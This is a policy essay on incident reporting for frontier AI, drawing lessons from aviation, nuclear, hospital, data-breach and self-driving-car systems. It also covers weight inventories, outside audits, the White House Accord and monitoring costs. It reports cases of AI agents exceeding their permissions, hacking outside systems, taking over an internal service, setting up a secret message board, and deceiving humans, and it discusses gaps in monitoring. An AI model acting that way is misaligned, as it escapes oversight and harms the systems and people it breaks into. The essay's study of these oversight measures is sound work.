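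The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to confess to it. In April 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the job as a neutral party with no power over pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation describes an incident on a form. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and address.
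2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear something up.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, with the date stamped on it, and removes anything else that could identify them. It later destroys the original report.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. Selected reports go into a public database without names.

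The pilot can keep the stamped strip as proof of having reported. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence. It also does not apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

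NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports so far, about one for every 280. It cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, but people often act on them. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather.

That ratio gives a rough idea of how much work a broad reporting rule for AI would create. The developer in the earlier example, whose agents exceeded their permissions ten times a day, would file 3,650 reports a year. Someone would have to read all of them, and at NASA's rate about 13 would lead to an alert.

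An EU regulation in force since 2015 makes reporting compulsory for the more serious aviation events and protects the people who report. Staff have 72 hours to report an occurrence on the official list, and their employer has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a real or possible safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and governments may not prosecute unintended breaches that they learn about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

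### Did reporting make flying safer?

The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reporting with contributing significantly to US airlines' safety record. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but many other things changed over the same period. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reporting and the warning device were introduced nationwide at about the same time, so no group of airlines had one without the other for comparison. NASA concedes that the number of accidents its system has prevented is "unknowable".

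The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety either. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. A similar fall in AI incident reports could mean that developers had run fewer tests or had stopped looking for incidents.

There is better evidence for some of the steps in between. Reports to NASA helped shape a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off, landing and other critical phases of flight. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots, found that confidential reports contained more about underlying weaknesses, as opposed to the last mistake before the incident. Pilots chose whether to report confidentially, so part of the difference may come from which pilots and incidents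 ended up in each group.

Lyle and Siao (2021), in *Analysis of the differences in perceptions of safety reporting systems*, surveyed pilots at a large airline and students on a university flying course. The two groups had witnessed a similar number of safety problems, but the airline pilots reported more often, and the students said worries about confidentiality were part of the reason. This supports NASA's design as a way of getting reports, but doesn't show how many crashes those reports prevent.

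In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport, including 85 when they were much closer. The regulator, the FAA, already had this data but had not acted on the pattern, whereas in 1974 the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

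### Nuclear plants report in hours and explain in 60 days

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its reporting deadlines by urgency. Power plant operators must notify it within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of events such as an automatic emergency shutdown, and within eight hours of some less urgent events, such as discovering that a safety barrier is seriously degraded. A written report is due within 60 days (30 days until 2001) and must give the cause, the corrective action and any similar earlier events at the plant. The commission publishes the reports, so operators of other plants can read them.

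Commission analysts use the reports to look for "precursors", events that could have led to a serious accident. They take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that further failures would have followed and damaged the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

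The commission's count of precursors fell during the 2010s, which could reflect better equipment and maintenance as much as better reporting. The reports also contain only what staff have noticed, and the acid at Davis-Besse had been causing damage for years before staff noticed the damage.

An incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977 should have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so nothing melted. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could be disastrous, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company didn't pass the warning on to operators. Eighteen months after the incident, a valve of the same kind stuck open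 at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

A precursor score would suit near misses in AI, such as the agents' takeover of an internal service that OpenAI's staff discovered in July 2026. Nuclear analysts can calculate such scores because they know from decades of records how often a given pump or valve fails. Nobody has these figures for sandboxes and monitoring systems, so developers would have to report failures consistently for some years before the scores were more than guesses.

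### Hospitals collected reports and changed little

Most studies of incident reporting start from the reports, so they miss incidents that nobody reported. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department started from patients' medical records instead. Reviewers had read the records of a national sample of Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) who left hospital in October 2008, and had identified the cases in which care had harmed them. The inspector general's staff then asked the hospitals which of these cases were in their incident reporting systems.

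| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Patient harm that reviewers found | 293 |
| Cases that hospital staff had reported | 40 |
| Cases that the hospital had investigated | 28 |
| Cases that led to a change in policy or practice | 5 |

Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported about 14% of the cases. For most of the rest, the hospitals said staff had not thought of the event as something to report.

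AI developers could test their own reporting in the same way. An outside reviewer would draw a sample of agent transcripts, look for incidents without consulting the company's incident list, and then count how many the list included. Anthropic did a partial version of this when it searched its old test runs and found three break-ins.

Carl Macrae, who has studied how airlines investigate incidents, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Hospitals concentrated on collecting as many reports as possible, while airlines put more effort into investigating the reports that reveal a new risk and making sure someone deals with it. The inspector general's figures fit this criticism, since only five of the 40 reported cases led to any change. Pierobon (2026) similarly argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting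 in aviation works only if staff believe a report will get a meaningful response.

Collecting near misses increases the number of reports to analyse. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The usual argument for including near misses is that an organisation can learn from them before anyone gets hurt, but it also means that analysts spend most of their time on events that did no harm.

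Medicine has also had trouble turning reports into rates. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 US reporting systems and warns that the size of a risk is hard to judge from reports without knowing how often people use the product. Fifty reports of a side effect suggest a much higher risk if a thousand people took the drug than if ten million did. The same applies to the AI break-ins. Anthropic gave both its number of incidents and its number of test runs, which gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000. California claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times, but doesn't give the total number of runs. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), there is still no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

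### Breach laws offer the best evidence of cause

From 2003, a California law required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal data. The other states passed similar laws at different times, so researchers could use states that did not yet have one as a comparison group, which aviation lacked.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, studied identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They compared how complaints changed in states that had adopted a disclosure law and in states that had not, which removes the effect of nationwide changes such as a new kind of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect,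 so the benefit was probably modest and hard to detect.

Some states also made companies report breaches to the state's attorney general. Kesari (2023), whose results Wei and Heim summarise, found that this requirement reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have taken more care once they knew a prosecutor would read about their breaches.

Kesari also found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report a breach even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Lawmakers could easily repeat the mistake by exempting encrypted model weights from incident reporting.

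How much of this would carry over to AI depends on why the laws worked. Customers who learn that a shop has lost their card number can cancel the card, which makes the number useless, but a developer cannot cancel a stolen model. The fear of having to report a theft would affect shops and developers in much the same way. However, the identity theft studies could compare thousands of complaints from 50 states, while frontier developers are too few, and thefts of their models too rare, for anyone to measure a reporting law's effect in this way.

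### Investigators who depend on nobody

A report contains what the reporter knows and chooses to tell, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can compel people to produce documents and testify. It has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975. It cannot fine anyone or make rules. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the transport department has 90 days to reply to recommendations addressed to it.

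Airlines and manufacturers send technical experts to help with investigations. Congress has barred people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to speak openly. Wei and Heim add that companies like to take part because they get access to information about the accident. METR's investigation at OpenAI had some of these features, but METR needed an invitation, and OpenAI chose the period METR could examine.

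The US government tried something similar for cyber security. President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time, and it had no power to demand documents.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a theft similar to the loss of a key that encrypts model weights. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which the company should already have retired, and used it to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed first, in June 2023, because it paid extra for detailed logs that many other customers did not have. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors and a poor security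 culture at Microsoft.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later found no evidence for part of that explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board asked about it repeatedly. When the report came out, Microsoft still did not know how the key had been stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to correct their first accounts in 2026. A company that is not obliged to correct its account may take a long time to do so.

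The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into US telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is harder to abolish because it exists under an act of Congress, whereas the review board existed only under a president's order. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends an investigative safety board for AI. If governments follow that advice, they should give the board its own statute and the power to demand evidence.

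### What Cruise left out

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for frontier AI because a few companies run constantly changing software and hold nearly all the evidence when something goes wrong. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered these companies to report serious crashes within one day of learning of them and to send an update after ten days. In 2025 it extended the one-day deadline to five days.

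On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The reports that Cruise filed one day and ten days after the crash both left out the dragging. At meetings with officials on 3 October, Cruise staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They tried to show it by playing a video of the whole crash, but the internet connection was poor. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, had known about the dragging before those meetings.

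Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to a Californian regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Cruise suffered more from California's suspension of its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

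California's frontier AI law calls for a "short and plain statement" of an incident. A true statement such as "Our car struck a pedestrian after another driver had hit her" could meet that standard but omit what the car did afterward. A better form would cover what the system did next, how it stopped and who got hurt at each stage. Officials would still need the power to ask for the raw video or, for an AI agent, the transcript.

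Vague rules make evasion easier. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's requirements for documents about safety defects were unclear, car makers sent misleading answers and denied that the problems were safety issues. One car maker later recalled cars for the same problem NHTSA had raised. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US schemes for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that companies complied less where verification or enforcement was weak. These are case studies, so other differences between the industries may explain part of the pattern.

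The crash reports also made carmakers look worse for monitoring their cars closely. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. NHTSA warned against ranking the makers, partly because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

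### How the systems compare

| System | Who reports | Protection from punishment | Who can investigate | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation (NASA) | Anyone in aviation, by choice | No fine or suspension for honest mistakes | The NTSB, for accidents | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |
| EU aviation | Staff and employers, by law; others by choice | Covers employers and governments, except for wilful or reckless acts | National accident investigators | Employers must tell staff about the follow-up |
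| US nuclear power | The plant's operator, by law | None for the company | The commission's inspectors | Published reports and warnings to other plants |
| US hospitals' own systems | Hospital staff | Depends on the hospital and state | Mostly the hospital itself | Often little |
| US data breaches | The company, by law | Generally none | State attorneys general | A notice to the victims |
| US self-driving cars | The company, by law | None | NHTSA | Public crash data |

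Systems that promise not to punish rely mainly on reports from individuals, while those that can punish rely mainly on reports from companies. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine US industries, found few systems that try to combine learning with punishment, because fines for past harm discourage the candour that learning requires. The usual solution is to have two separate systems. Gailmard and colleagues likewise recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and a voluntary channel for the rest.

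### What would work for a few rival companies

Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's system would suit AI. AI developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes together with labour unions, which are rare at AI companies. The FAA also works very closely with the airlines, and a similar relationship in AI could lead to the companies steering their regulator.

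Experience on the US railways partly supports this pessimism. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them too, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, the seven largest freight companies promised to join. By the following January only one had signed up, for a trial with about 1,000 workers. Much of the argument was about when a company could still discipline a worker who had reported a mistake, so rivalry was not the main obstacle.

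Because the frontier AI industry is small, a reporting system with half a dozen developers would cover most of it, and they could all attend the same meeting. But the industry's size also makes reports hard to anonymize. NASA receives more than 300 aviation incident reports on an average day, so removing the name and a few details from a pilot's report is usually enough to hide who wrote it. If an AI report describes agents that set up a secret message board during a hacking test, others in the industry will know whose agents they were. To protect the developer's identity, the body that receives such reports could publish only the technical flaw, or wait until several companies have reported something similar.

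An AI reporting system would also need an organisation to fill NASA's role. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive reports and could also suspend models, putting it in the same position as the FAA before 1976. A government laboratory with technical staff and no power to penalise would be better suited to running the voluntary channel. It would need strong security, since the experts that Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worry about data leaking from incident reports and about attacks on the reporting system itself. NASA reduces that risk by destroying the original reports. An AI body could do the same with voluntary reports if developers had to keep the underlying logs themselves.

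NASA's immunity terms would need rewriting for AI engineers, who have no licence for a regulator to suspend but could lose their jobs. The European aviation rule fits better because it restrains the employer. Suppose an engineer leaves a checkpoint in an open storage account and reports it within ten days. Under such a rule, the company could close the account and retrain the engineer, but could not dismiss them for the mistake. The rule would not protect an engineer who had sold the checkpoint.

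Immunity for whole companies is riskier. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they promptly disclose a violation and correct it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for more than a week with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and six turned out to have cracks. FAA inspectors who had objected made the matter public a year later, and Southwest paid $7.5 million. A similar rule for AI should apply only if the developer stops the dangerous activity at once, and someone other than the official who regularly deals with the company should check that it has stopped.

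Fear of lawsuits could undermine any of these schemes. Wei and Heim note that companies expecting a lawsuit may deliberately write less down, and that in one survey 72% of doctors said they would report more if courts could not demand their reports. California's case against OpenAI gives every developer a reason to keep its internal reviews short. The NTSB's arrangement partly addresses this problem by keeping the board's conclusions out of damages cases while leaving the underlying facts available to the courts.

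Feedback should be the easiest feature to copy. An agency that learns of a dangerous storage setting could warn every other frontier developer by phone the same day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded the state's law, points out that regulators could address some of the reported risks under their existing powers.

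Reports should also come from outside the companies. A study of collisions between wildlife and airliners, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of them, through one main channel and at least ten smaller ones. California's reporting system is open to the public as well as developers, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report a break-in even before it knew whose agents were responsible.

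## Public accountability and outside checks

People outside a developer usually cannot see its asset inventory or the machines listed in it. They have to rely on what the company and the government publish, and on the few people who have had access, such as employees and invited auditors.

Even a developer acting in good faith can get its own account wrong. When Anthropic searched its old tests for break-ins in July 2026, it missed a set of transcripts because its list of tests with internet access was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside reader, and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

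### What developers publish

California's SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to include an inventory or even the number of copies of the weights. A developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years so an investigator can ask for it later. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

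A company can promise more in a voluntary policy than in the framework the state enforces. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. But it gives outsiders the least assurance about internally deployed models, which are also the hardest for them to observe.

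Risk reports reveal more than frameworks because they describe what has happened. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, under a policy that, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it can change at any time. The August 2026 report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In it, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

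Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing failures. The list in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case of agents that had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring or restrictions. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic left out other failures or never noticed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains little about the weights themselves, and the subsection on weight security in its misalignment chapter is less than a page long.

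### State summaries and public databases

California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services has to combine the figures and leave out names and anything that could endanger trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary may contain only one or two numbers.

Starting the same day, the state's attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from employees. The two summaries could be more informative together than separately. If employees had filed a dozen reports and the companies none, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

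Large developers also send the emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Like incident reports, these summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state should have more information than it can publish.

Public incident databases depend mostly on the press. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone and links each incident to news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to scan the news for incidents. These databases make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes its account of an incident. However, they can contain only incidents that are already public. Claude's January break-in did not become public until September, and a theft of model weights might never make the news.

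### Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can see things that outsiders can't, such as an alert that someone closed too quickly. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can fix the problem. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

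SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover an employee who reports a gap in an asset inventory. Suppose a storage engineer finds 40 unlisted checkpoints on a poorly guarded server, and a manager tells the engineer to forget about it. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The unlisted checkpoints would probably meet neither condition, unless the company had claimed in its published framework that it tracks every copy. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, but SB 53 doesn't require an inventory, so a gap in one may not be a violation.

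The engineer would have a better chance in the EU. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. A company that follows the Commission's code has promised to keep a registry of where its unreleased weights are, so leaving entries out would at least break that commitment. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, provides no channel for whistleblowers.

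Contracts have kept AI staff quiet before. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Some employees resign and speak publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, left in 2026 and said that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that Robinson also argued the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws. Such testimony is well-informed evidence of whether a company takes its own documents seriously, but outsiders can't learn from it where the model weights are.

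Information that reaches journalists can be more specific. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An invited reviewer can compare a company's public account with its private one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment had been low in mid-July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only evidence was the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of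 it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

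Based on the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this criticism to be published.

The review was also limited because the reviewers had only Anthropic's description of the evidence, with no transcripts or logs to check it against. They could find weak arguments, but they could not have found an incident that Anthropic had missed.

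METR has had more access for other reviews, although the public didn't always learn more. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists in a table which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement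 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too.

### How independent is an invited auditor?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR much wider access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the information and share their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

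Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with less access, and those at the lowest of three levels carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that they won't invite it back. METR is funded by donations, but it also uses free access to AI companies' models in its research, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

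Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's figures support his doubt. Its scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. If six people each read one transcript a minute for eight hours every working day, they would need more than 12 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude for this step instead. Outside reviewers will also have to use AI or samples, and if they use the developer's own model, they will be relying on a system they are supposed to check.

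Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but treated both as near misses. An auditor's copy of a weight inventory would show attackers where to find the weights, so auditors should read the inventory on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

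### What the White House Accord requires

Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
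2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor to assess controls it designed.

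On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
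| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before there have to be any standards to audit against.

None of the four layers requires the company to keep an inventory of weights or report incidents to anyone outside it. The closest commitment is a general promise to identify and resolve "any issues" promptly, and the December milestones add neither requirement. An auditor could still ask for an inventory, since it is hard to judge whether the controls on a model work without knowing where the model is. The minimum standards due in January could easily require an inventory.

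Separately, the administration's AI task force planned at an October meeting to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government in advance and to systematically report security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. The task force did not discuss new laws at that meeting. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that when Trump announced the group, nothing gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. If its reporting system is also voluntary, it will depend on companies choosing to report their own failures.

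### RAND's four options

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern security at frontier developers. The study's ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects developers and can penalise or suspend them | High | High | High |
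| Authorisation for federal use | Only developers that pass an outside audit may sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices; the government offers intelligence, tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | None imposed |

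In the table, the options with higher security and compliance also impose a greater burden. The government option has the strictest standards because developers can't opt out. If the government instead made the rules a condition of federal contracts, companies could avoid them by giving up those contracts, and more would be tempted to do so if the rules were very strict. An industry consortium may similarly lower its standards to keep its members, though they might follow the rules more willingly because they helped write them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe should lean towards the government option, and that a less burdensome option may be justified for those who are less worried.

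The Accord is closest to self-regulation, with an outside auditor added. To become a certification scheme, it would need common standards that a company could fail and a certificate that somebody could withdraw. All three options with binding rules include incident reporting, but only the government option also lists whistleblower protection and break-in attempts by the government itself. Both matter for model weights, because an employee or a government tester might find a copy that the developer has lost track of.

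### How much should the public see?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their incidents and inventories private. A public list of storage sites would help a thief find the least guarded copy, and a detailed account of a gap in monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit the gap.

Delaying publication removes most of the security risk of disclosing gaps that a developer can close. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. A developer could publish its incidents on similar terms, provided the period is fixed, because a developer that chose its own date could wait indefinitely. Delay is less useful for facts that stay sensitive, such as which buildings hold the model weights.

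Lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little and record less. Summaries without names give only limited protection because the industry is so small. A legal duty to keep logs and inventories for a set number of years, whether or not developers published anything, would help more. Developers could not then lawfully protect themselves by recording less. Because courts could still demand the records, the duty would do more to preserve evidence than to protect companies.

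Another reply is to let an auditor see everything and publish only the finding. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR objects to relying on such verdicts. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so a verdict depends on difficult judgements, and that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and judge for themselves. Publishing the evidence would also let competitors copy safety practices that work, and help everyone tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some details to protect trade secrets.

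The objection is convincing for risk assessments. It seems weaker for inventories, because whether a file on a server appears in a list is a question of fact on which two competent auditors should agree. To find unlisted copies, the auditors would have to choose files on the machines and look them up in the inventory, as well as choosing inventory entries and looking for them on the machines.

Suppose an auditor picks 300 weight and checkpoint files at random from the machines and finds all of them in the inventory. If 1% of the files were unlisted, the chance of this result would be only about 5%, so the unlisted share is probably below 1%. A developer with 10,000 such files could still have dozens of unlisted copies. The auditor could inform the public without giving much help to a thief by publishing the number of files checked, the number missing from the inventory and the time staff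 took to explain them.

The auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered the inventory before the visit. A developer could publish a hash of the whole inventory every month, after adding a long random number to the file so that nobody could test guesses about its contents. The hash would reveal nothing about the weights, but if someone later changed an old entry, the file would no longer match the published hash. A match would show only that the file is unchanged, so the auditor would still have to inspect the machines to check whether the entries are correct.

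## What these measures cost

Developers have published very little about what it costs them to keep records, monitor their models and report incidents. Some of these costs can be roughly estimated, but others can only be guessed.

### Computing power

The best figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI said in August 2026 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to get output) that it monitors. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need much more computing power, so more false alarms would raise the figure. OpenAI says it already varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research, so it is a poor guide to the computing power needed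 to monitor customers.

The invented reinforcement learning run from earlier used 20,000 chips for 11 days. Suppose 15,000 of the chips generate the model's attempts and the rest update the weights. Monitoring the attempts would take the equivalent of another 3,000 chips, or about 790,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that adds $2.4 million to a run costing $15.8 million, or 15%. Monitoring would add almost nothing to the cost of ordinary pre-training, because the model isn't using tools or acting on anything.

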